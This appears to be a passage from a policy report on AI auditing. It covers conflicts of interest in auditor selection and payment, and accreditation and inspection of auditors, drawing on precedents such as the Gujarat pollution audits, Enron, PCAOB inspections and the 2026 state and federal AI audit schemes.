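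In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

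The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent when it was up to one and a half times the limit.

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help an auditor get work. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would have reason to skip the measurements. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could invent the readings and keep the extra money, or share it with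 the plant.

The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some separate evidence about its effect. When it began, the pollution auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. This suggests the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

The results may not carry over fully to AI. A second team could rerun tests on the same version of a model, just as it can measure the same chimney ten days later, but it would find it harder to recheck an auditor's opinion that managers take warnings seriously. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model in depth. With so few, auditors and back-checkers would soon know one another. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat the two groups might have begun to collude if the scheme had lasted longer.

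### Enron and the credit rating agencies

Financial regulators made smaller changes, even though the failures they faced were larger. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, so an Andersen partner who upset Enron risked losing both.

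Keller Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Andersen's customers abandoned it after the Enron scandal. Andersen therefore did suffer the penalty DeAngelo describes for large firms, but too late to protect Enron's investors. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying big accounting firms because so few are left, and that an accounting firm for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000.

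The US Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars a listed company's auditor from selling it certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of its financial information systems. It also makes the board's audit committee, rather than the managers, responsible for hiring and overseeing the auditor, but this means the company's directors still choose the auditor, and the company still pays for the audit.

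A ban on other services leaves the main fee in place, and the credit rating agencies show how much harm such a fee can do. Before 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. If an agency refused a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. Investors relied on the ratings, many of which proved worthless when the American housing market fell. The government had certified the agencies, but Scholl thinks it would have made no sense for the agencies to behave differently, because any penalty was years away and a strict agency would have lost business immediately.

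Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that support this account. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that handled the ratings business, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

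In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which banks would pay the rating agencies up front. An agency could then keep its fee even if the bank disliked the rating, but the bank could still take its next bundle to another agency.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

The main remedies differ in how much of the auditee's power over the auditor they remove.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
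|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The auditee, for a limited period | The auditee |
| "Skilled person" review in UK finance | The regulator or the auditee | The auditee |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool |
| Fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | A fund administrator | A levy on companies |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums |
| Public auditor | The government | Taxpayers, or industry through fees |

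Rotation is the mildest way to protect an auditor's independence. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must step aside after five years, but the audit firm can stay. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change firms as well, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The European Union generally requires companies to change firms after ten years, though extensions are possible.

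Rotation limits how familiar an auditor becomes with the auditee and reduces the future income the auditor could lose. If the testing firm in the earlier example had only one more year on its contract, a critical report would cost it an expected $40,000 instead of $200,000. But the auditee still picks the next auditor, who has to learn the organisation from the beginning. In Gujarat, a three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports.

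Auditors may be lenient with a company they hope to work for, and a cooling-off period reduces that incentive. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. An AI rule could also bar a developer's former employees from assessing it soon after they leave. One year would probably be too short if they still owned its shares.

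Having a regulator assign the auditor changes the incentive more, because the auditee can no longer reward leniency with another contract. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank to be reviewed by a "skilled person", a specialist whom either the regulator or the bank appoints. The bank pays in both cases, but paying gives it much less influence when the regulator chose the reviewer and will choose the next one.

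A regulator that assigns auditors can choose them by lottery or match each one to the task. A lottery is hard to manipulate, but might result in a hacking expert assessing biological risks. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when auditors need time to learn a client's systems, which would suit frontier AI.

Levies and pooled funds separate paying the auditor from choosing it. Kalkar and colleagues cite two precedents. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, collects compulsory fees from listed companies, and drug companies have paid fees towards government review of their products since 1992. The PCAOB is only a partial precedent, because its fees pay for overseeing auditors, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

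Their own proposal goes further and would require AI companies by law to pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale based on the expected work. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would have any role in governing the fund's administrator, which would invite qualified IVOs to bid for each assessment. It would compare prices only among bids that met its requirements for expertise and security. A company could object to the chosen IVO over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

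The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed each stage of the work and would not see the findings. The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result. Nor would it earn more for reporting more faults, since that might tempt it to exaggerate. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto. These tests are the nearest equivalent to the back-checks in Gujarat, and cutting them to save money would be a mistake.

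The fund would make every IVO depend on one customer, so a badly run administrator could do more damage than a single bad client. A few very large companies would also provide most of the money and could lobby to keep the levy low. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that a publicly accountable body approve the fees and budget.

Voluntary funds are easier to start but depend on the funder's continued goodwill. Meta, the owner of Facebook, put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but the Board still needs Meta to add more.

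Insurers could also choose and pay the assessors. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, favours compulsory liability insurance for AI developers because insurers would stake their own capital on their risk assessments. An insurer that accepts a flattering report may later have to pay the claims.

This incentive weakens for the worst accidents. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion or $50 billion of damage, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the larger accident. Insurers also need records of past losses to set prices. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, says these records are missing for AI and warns about standard policy clauses that exclude AI risks.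 It recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, like the one for nuclear accidents. A backstop could make insurance available, but insurers would still not bear losses above their policy limits. Insurance therefore seems better suited to common, moderate harms than to rare disasters.

### Public auditors

Governments can also carry out audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, to see when governments do this. The regimes include those for civil aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, radio devices, medical software and the accounts of listed companies.

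The study treats the choice as a trade-off between independence and efficiency. Public bodies are potentially the most independent auditors, but they are slow to add staff or change direction. Auditors chosen by the auditee can draw on a flexible market of specialists but have a reason to be lenient. Auditors appointed by a public body fall in between. They want to please the body that may appoint them again, which helps if that body wants accurate reports.

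Stein and colleagues ranked the regimes by the severity and uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking compliance and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies were more involved where these factors were high and where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

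For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could run simpler tests and examine governance and security. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

The nine cases show what governments have done, but Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how well the regimes work or establish what caused the differences between them. Some of their measures are rough, such as using the number of news search results to gauge public concern. A public body can also be heavily involved formally but rely on the auditee in practice, as when the US aviation regulator delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

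Still, the recommendation points in a sensible direction. Frontier models have so few developers that a public team could examine every one, and an error could harm people who have no contract with anyone involved. Public auditors would face different pressure, from politicians who want a national company to win or who dislike its owner. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the body that oversees IVOs from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps.

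### The dispute over competing private verifiers

In 2026, the most prominent American proposals relied on private verifiers. The non-profit Fathom has promoted one in which the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and companies opt in. A company that passes gets a signal of safety that customers can trust and more certainty about its legal position. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents this as combining public accountability with technical skill that governments lack. Supporters also expect competition to keep the verifiers' methods up to date.

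Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, and Hadfield, the scholar who developed the related idea of "regulatory markets", argue that the alternative is to rely on whatever companies choose to disclose (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). The public learned about the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer only because the companies reported them.

Scholl accepts that developers should not judge themselves, but he thinks competing IVOs would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies. Each would apply the government's minimum rules and compete for clients on speed and cost. A licence would not prevent this, since the government had also certified the rating agencies.

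Scholl doubts that customers would insist on anything stricter. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because they don't want their own property to burn. But much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people other than the buyer, so a company buying one might see a lightly checked developer as one that concentrates on useful features. He considers assigning verifiers at random, but objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods.

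The two sides are closer than this suggests. Fathom says that participation should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, and concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. It also criticises OpenAI's proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors, and notes that Anthropic's includes pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. But LawAI notes that the IVO proposals would typically let developers choose and pay the verifier. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

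Scholl is right about markets in which the developer chooses its auditor, but his objection to random assignment is weaker because randomly assigned auditors can still compete on accuracy. In the second year in Gujarat, auditors could earn a larger fee for accurate work and could not win a plant's business by being lenient. The administrator of an AI fund could similarly give more work to the IVOs with the best records.

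That requires a way to measure accuracy, which repeat tests would provide for some findings. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person relying on an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could plant a fault in a test version of a model and record which IVOs found it. Neither method would show who was right about a catastrophe that might happen once in 20 years, so an IVO's record would be least useful for assessing its most important judgements.

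### A small professional world

Contract rules do not cover every tie between assessors and developers. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, was previously OpenAI's policy chief. Fortune (2026) reported that an institute he founded had received donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Fathom also funded the institute. Hadfield set out an earlier version of Fathom's model in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. Rumman Chowdhury, who helped propose the compulsory fund, runs an evaluation company that could bid for its money.

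An outsider deciding whom to trust would want to know about these connections, but someone who has them can still make sound arguments and be strict with a developer. Brundage said the donors from AI companies "would love to see more accountability", and people who leave a developer over safety may be its harshest critics.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based partly on interviews with evaluators, reports that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might assess, and that the field has no shared definition of independence. Clients often find evaluators through reputation and personal networks. Chowdhury told Fathom that it is currently "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator.

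Friendship and career hopes may soften an audit report. A small community can also overlook risks without any favouritism, because people who trained together and read the same research may agree too quickly about which dangers to test for. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current plans for IVOs concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms. They admit that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify than financial ones, and they offer no method for finding them.

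They would bar anyone who directly owns shares in a company, or whose immediate family member does, from evaluating it. They would also forbid IVOs to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The rule on shares should also cover shares in competitors, since someone who owns part of one developer could profit from a damaging report on another. A rule this broad would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, because developers commonly pay their staff partly in shares. An audit team could still ask those people technical questions, as long as members with no stake decided what to test and report.

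## Competence and accreditation: who checks the auditors

Rules about shares and fees can remove an auditor's reasons to be lenient, but they don't make the auditor good at testing AI models. Readers can't easily judge that skill because they can't watch the audit. This second information asymmetry can do the same kinds of damage as the first.

Suppose two firms offer to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One employs virologists, tests the model for three months and charges $500,000. The other spends a week testing it on published exam questions and charges $50,000. Either firm might report that it found no serious risk. A developer that only needs a report will prefer the cheaper firm, so careful auditors will lose business. The expensive firm could also win the contract and then send trainees instead of the virologists.

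Competence in AI auditing is hard to define because no single person has all the expertise required. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, which call for experts in subjects from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. Kalkar and colleagues add skills such as interviewing and designing experiments. They would approve an independent verification organization (IVO) only for stated kinds of work, so a team qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not be allowed to assess hacking tools. If no single IVO had enough expertise, several could work together, with one accountable for the result.

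They also distinguish the evaluator's skill from the validity of the method. Checking a skilled auditor's qualifications would not reveal that it was using the wrong test.

### Four ways to check an auditor

Authorities check auditors in four main ways, which prove different things.

| Check | What the auditor does | What it proves | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gives an authority its name and details | Who the auditor is and where to send a complaint | Whether the auditor is competent |
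| Licensing | Satisfies an authority before it may do the work at all | The auditor met a minimum requirement when it applied | How well it works now |
| Accreditation | Lets a specialist body examine its staff, procedures and some of its work | The auditor is able to do a stated kind of audit | Whether it did a particular audit well |
| Inspection | Hands over the files of finished audits | Whether it did those audits properly | What happened in the audits nobody inspected |

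Registration proves the least, but it makes the other checks easier because inspectors need to know which auditors exist. A licence has the most legal force, since nobody may work without one, but the authority may have granted it after reading a few documents. Accreditation is often voluntary, and customers can ignore it.

The name legislators give a scheme is a poor guide to what it proves about an auditor. California's new "registration" for AI auditors includes rules of conduct. Its "designation" of IVOs is closer to accreditation than to a licence, because organisations can assess models without it.

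### The chain behind a certificate

A hospital choosing diagnostic software might find that one supplier has a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The certificate usually depends on a chain of checks. A certifier audited the supplier, and an accreditation body examined the certifier by reading its files and watching its auditors at work with clients. Accreditation bodies from other countries review that body in turn, so that a certificate from one country is credible in another.

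ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for certifiers of management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for the bodies that accredit those certifiers. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier can't sell a client consultancy on the system it certifies, and the person who decides whether to grant a certificate can't have been on the audit team. The certifier must also return at least once a year and repeat the full audit every three years.

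ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. An auditor who has spent 20 years in factories knows how to check that a company corrected a fault, but might not notice that a supplier tested its scan-reading software on the same scans it used for training, which makes the results look far too good.

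The hospital has to read the certificate carefully, because anyone can set up as a certifier without accreditation and issue a similar one, and an accredited certifier may be approved for other standards but not this one. Even if the whole chain of accreditation is sound, the standard covers management systems, so the certificate gives the hospital little evidence about how often the software misses a tumour.

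The supplier pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. In the United States, accreditation bodies compete for certifiers' business. The European Union prevents such competition by having each member state appoint a single national accreditation body, which may not seek a profit.

The chain of checks failed in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while holding a certificate from the German firm TÜV Rheinland, one of the EU's notified bodies. TÜV Rheinland examined the company's quality system but announced its visits in advance, and staff hid the silicone before the auditors arrived. French authorities took the implants off the market in 2010. The EU later tightened its supervision of notified bodies for medical devices and required them to make unannounced visits to manufacturers. Unannounced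 visits are a simple improvement, and they would also help with an AI developer that tidies up its records before an audit.

### Inspecting the accountants

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another. Around the time Enron collapsed, Deloitte completed a review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave it a clean report. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms, with staff who do not audit companies themselves.

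A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. Every year the board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some finished audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

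In 2023, the inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed. The accounts themselves may still have been correct, and inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits. But the auditors were qualified accountants working under detailed standards for firms that expected an inspection. AI auditors have none of these advantages yet, so their work is unlikely to be better.

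In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) studied small audit firms after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. More than 600 firms, each with fewer than 100 listed clients, left the market. On average, they had worse reviews than the firms that stayed. Their former clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the coming year, after switching auditors. Auditors who want to keep a client are reluctant to give this warning, so the new auditors were probably more candid. However, the Act changed many things at once, and the departures also left companies with fewer audit firms to choose from.

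*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) makes a better comparison, between foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect and those whose governments refused to let it. Both groups had clients listed in the United States, and they looked similar before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection gave more going concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits, but those differences would not easily explain a gap that appeared only when inspections began.

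*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared companies that the regime reached at different times. Share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under public oversight, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable.

The inspection reports did less to help companies choose between auditors. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that clients did not seem to treat the PCAOB's reports as a useful signal of quality. The board publishes its findings on individual audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's overall quality control private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a reason to fix them, but leaves readers without the information that would best distinguish one firm from another.

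### What training changes

Large brands pay auditors to check working conditions in the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits, using the records of one large auditing company. The auditors looked for code-of-conduct violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits.

Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when all their members were men, when one of them had visited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. Auditing experience therefore seems to help teams report more violations, although returning to the same factory seems to have the opposite effect. An AI audit regime could apply both findings by rotating assessors between developers instead of leaving them at one company for years.

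The researchers did not assign auditors at random, and nobody went back to count the real violations, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A well-trained team might report more violations because it is stricter about minor ones, or because the audit company sends its best people to the worst factories. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain if all qualified auditors are interchangeable. A brand that knew only that an audit company was certified as employing qualified auditors would not have known which kind of team had audited its supplier.

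### The regress of mistrust

If readers need someone to check the auditor, they may also need someone to check that person. Michael Power called this a regress of mistrust. Adding a layer implies that the one below can't be trusted, but the people in the new layer are just as capable of error and favouritism.

The accounting firm KPMG compromised inspections by the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Some of its partners then had the working papers for those audits revised. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in its auditors' training exams.

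The regress is a real difficulty, but each layer doesn't have to be better than the last. The small testing firm in the earlier example expected to lose $200,000 by reporting a fault, but only $100,000 by concealing it (a 5 per cent chance of losing $2 million). Suppose an inspector now re-examines one audit in ten and spots 80 per cent of the concealed faults in those audits. The chance of discovery rises to about 12.6 per cent and the expected cost of concealment to $252,000, which is more than the cost of reporting. Reporting would still be slightly cheaper if the inspector missed nearly half of the concealed faults. A fairly mediocre inspector can therefore keep many auditors honest, as long as they don't know which files the inspector will open. The KPMG scheme was so damaging because it gave auditors that information.

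It also helps to test auditors on cases where the examiner already knows the answer, so that the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Forensic laboratories use these proficiency tests, and Kalkar and colleagues want them for AI evaluators, if possible hidden among ordinary cases so that evaluators don't know when they are being tested. For example, an examiner could plant ten faults in a model and require auditors to find at least seven. An auditor with an 80 per cent chance of finding each fault would pass about 88 per cent of the time, and one with a 40 per cent chance would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. A shorter test would let in more weak auditors. With three planted faults and a pass mark of two, the weaker auditor would pass about 35 per cent of the time.

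The examiner can only plant kinds of fault that people already know about. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the standard ISO/IEC 17043 to the organisations that run these tests, so somebody would have to check those organisations too.

Repeat audits check auditors' work on real cases. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body overseeing IVOs review a random sample of engagements, the most consequential ones, and any that attract credible complaints. It would accept each piece of work, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the IVO would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. The overseer would not conduct evaluations itself, because it would then be competing with the IVOs it judges.

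Courts provide a check outside the accreditation chain, because an injured person can sue an auditor without the accreditor's approval. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability. The Great American AI Act, a US federal discussion draft of June 2026, would instead protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since a developer could otherwise use lawsuits to frighten a critical auditor. But the draft would also protect careless auditors, and carelessness is far more common than deliberate fraud. Congress could protect auditors from suits by the companies they criticise and still let victims sue over negligent work.

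An authority can also withdraw an auditor's approval, but only if it can manage without that auditor. If only five firms are qualified and one loses its approval, developers may face long delays. Kalkar and colleagues propose smaller penalties, such as a deadline for corrections or a pause on new assignments. These are easier to use, so auditors are more likely to fear them.

### The schemes for AI auditors

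Legislators have so far checked either the developer or the auditor, and seldom both.

| Scheme | Who must have an audit | Who approves auditors | Competence and independence | Status and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs that apply | Expertise in AI risk; sufficiently expert staff; no operational or management dependence on the auditee; fees can't depend on the result | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
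| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but it covers audits of controls needed to comply with state law | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | A team with the necessary skills; no interest likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | No state body; the developer hires the auditor | Demonstrated competence, including in frontier model safety; financial independence from frontier companies | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 |
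| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody; companies can volunteer | The Department of Consumer Protection can select up to five IVOs | Expert-led organisations that assess systems against state standards | Passed in May 2026 as a pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act (US) | The largest frontier developers, every six months | The Department of Commerce would license IVOs | A federal AI centre, CAISI, would develop evaluation frameworks and standards | Introduced in July 2026 |
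| EU AI Act | Providers of some high-risk systems | An authority in each member state designates notified bodies | Enough in-house expertise to judge the evidence; no part in designing or selling the system, and no consultancy on it | In force since August 2024; rules on notified bodies apply from August 2025 |

Illinois has the firmest duty to have an audit done but the weakest check on auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but there is no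 equivalent for frontier models. No agency approves auditors beforehand, so the state would probably have to argue about an auditor's competence after the audit, in a case against the developer.

Lawyers also disagree about what the Illinois auditor has to examine. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to the section on the developer's published safety framework, as does the law firm Wilson Sonsini. On the narrower reading, much of the work is checking whether the company followed its own procedures and gave the responsible managers enough authority. An experienced accountant could do much of this, but would need help judging whether the company's tests were any good.

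California has done the reverse and written rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and independence before designating it an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses. It must report each year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, based on matters such as false statements, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

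The agency will look for existing standards and revise its requirements as technology changes. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are realistic, but their employers would prefer auditors who are easy to satisfy. An earlier version of the bill included an AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law left it out. California may therefore approve auditors as competent before anyone has settled what a competent audit of a frontier model includes.

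AB 1405, the companion law, has more detailed rules of conduct. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a firm registers by supplying its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure, and doesn't have to pass a test. Once registered, it can't assign an auditor to a company where that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with the auditee during an audit, and the firm must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

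The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and on the skills of the team if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards require competence, but accountants wrote them for accountants' usual work. When the agency decides that an accounting firm has broken the law, it refers the matter to the state's Board of Accountancy, whose expertise is also in accounting. The exemption saves accounting firms from having to follow two sets of rules, but it may give big firms an easy route into a field where they have little experience.

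Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can then investigate. Such reports are a weak basis for supervision, because the public doesn't see the work and a developer is unlikely to complain about an auditor who was too lenient. The auditor's employees are the most likely to report misconduct, and the law protects them from retaliation. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and found very little.

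Connecticut's pilot, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, encourages companies to volunteer by letting those that pass use the result as evidence in a civil case. The FRONTIER AI Act would combine compulsory assessments with licensed assessors, which Illinois and California have kept separate. In September, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote on the bill.

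The EU's scheme has the most complete chain of oversight for auditors. To become a "notified body", an auditor applies to an authority in its own country, often with a certificate from the national accreditation body. The European Commission and other member states can object, and the national authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the auditor's status. But notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems. Notified bodies do not approve general-purpose models as such.

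California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also asked a group of experts to report in November 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio, he asked them whether to require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit. The second question matters more for competence. An agency can't sensibly remove an auditor for poor work until it has some idea of what good work looks like, and standards would fill that gap in SB 813.

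### How soon to accredit

Illinois will require audits from 1 January 2028, the same day California's criteria for designating IVOs are due. Developers will therefore have to choose their first Illinois auditors before either state has had time to approve any. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay before audits begin gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the law needs.

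The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which methods deserve approval. Official criteria written in 2023 would probably have focused on what chatbots say, and would have been little help with the AI agents that attacked business and government websites in 2026. Once an authority approves a method, auditors buy equipment and train staff for it, so they will resist a change. Existing firms can also use the rules to keep others out. If an IVO needs three years' experience of testing frontier models, only firms that developers have already given access to their models can qualify.

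Citizen Portal reports that, at a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. It warned that a registry without such standards would breed distrust. The warning has some merit, since people may mistake a state registration number for a mark of quality, even though the law requires a notice that it isn't one. But registration itself doesn't prescribe an audit method and excludes hardly anyone. The agency's main problem may be the cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill.

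Strict approval can also leave too few auditors. The EU made notified bodies, the organizations that certify medical devices, apply again under tougher rules that took full effect in 2021. The approved bodies could not review every device in time, so in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet the new rules. If an AI law required an approved auditor to review each release and there were too few auditors, regulators would likewise have to delay products or relax the rule.

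Waiting also does harm, because weak auditors meanwhile win clients, publish reassuring reports and acquire a reputation that readers can't easily test. The 600 or so small accounting firms that left after 2002 suggest that this can happen even in an old profession with exams and licences. Many of them had kept auditing listed companies until they faced the prospect of inspection.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest approving auditors in stages. An authority would first check what it can verify now, such as auditors' technical knowledge, subject expertise and quality management, and would require validated methods as they become available. Auditors would have to say when no reliable method existed for a question. Approval should expire after a year or two, so that a firm can't stay approved while using methods that no longer work.

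Inspection of auditors' work should start earlier than most of the schemes allow. Even before the science of AI testing is settled, an inspector can see that an auditor skipped half its plan, sent people who had never tested a model, or drew a firm conclusion from 20 attempts. California could inspect a random sample of finished audits from the first year, while keeping entry requirements modest. New firms would get a chance to prove themselves, and the state would learn which methods work before it required any of them.

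## Reports and consequences

If an independent auditor finds that an AI developer's safeguards don't work and tells only the developer's managers, customers and the public know no more than before. A sound finding closes the information gap between the developer and the people who rely on it only when those people can read and understand the finding. They are no safer until somebody fixes the fault.

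### What a useful report contains

A hypothetical developer claims that its chat assistant refuses to write working attack software. In March, the developer hires an auditor to check the claim. Each part of the auditor's report prevents a different misreading.

| Part | Entry in the imaginary report | What readers might assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3.0 of the assistant, as the public could use it in March, with the safety filter on | The auditor examined all the developer's models |
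| Criteria | The developer's own published rule; three security experts decide what counts as "working" | The auditor judged the rule strict enough |
| Evidence seen | 3,000 attempts by eight testers; the developer's own test results; five interviews | The auditor saw everything |
| Evidence refused | Customers' conversations, which the developer withheld on privacy grounds | No real user has succeeded |
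| Level of assurance | Limited | The conclusion is close to certain |
| Conclusion | No attempt produced working attack software | No attempt ever could |
| Lapse | Any change to the model, filter or connected tools, and in any case after six months | The conclusion holds until the next audit |

The report should also state how often the assistant could give way without the tests detecting it. If it gave way on average once in 10,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts would still produce no failures about 74 per cent of the time.

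Accountants signal the level of assurance partly through wording. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who has done enough work for "reasonable" assurance gives a direct opinion that the subject meets the criteria. One who has done less work gives "limited" assurance and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. Few lay readers would notice the difference, so a report should also state the level plainly. In AI audits, the AI Assurance Levels would show how much assurance a report gives.

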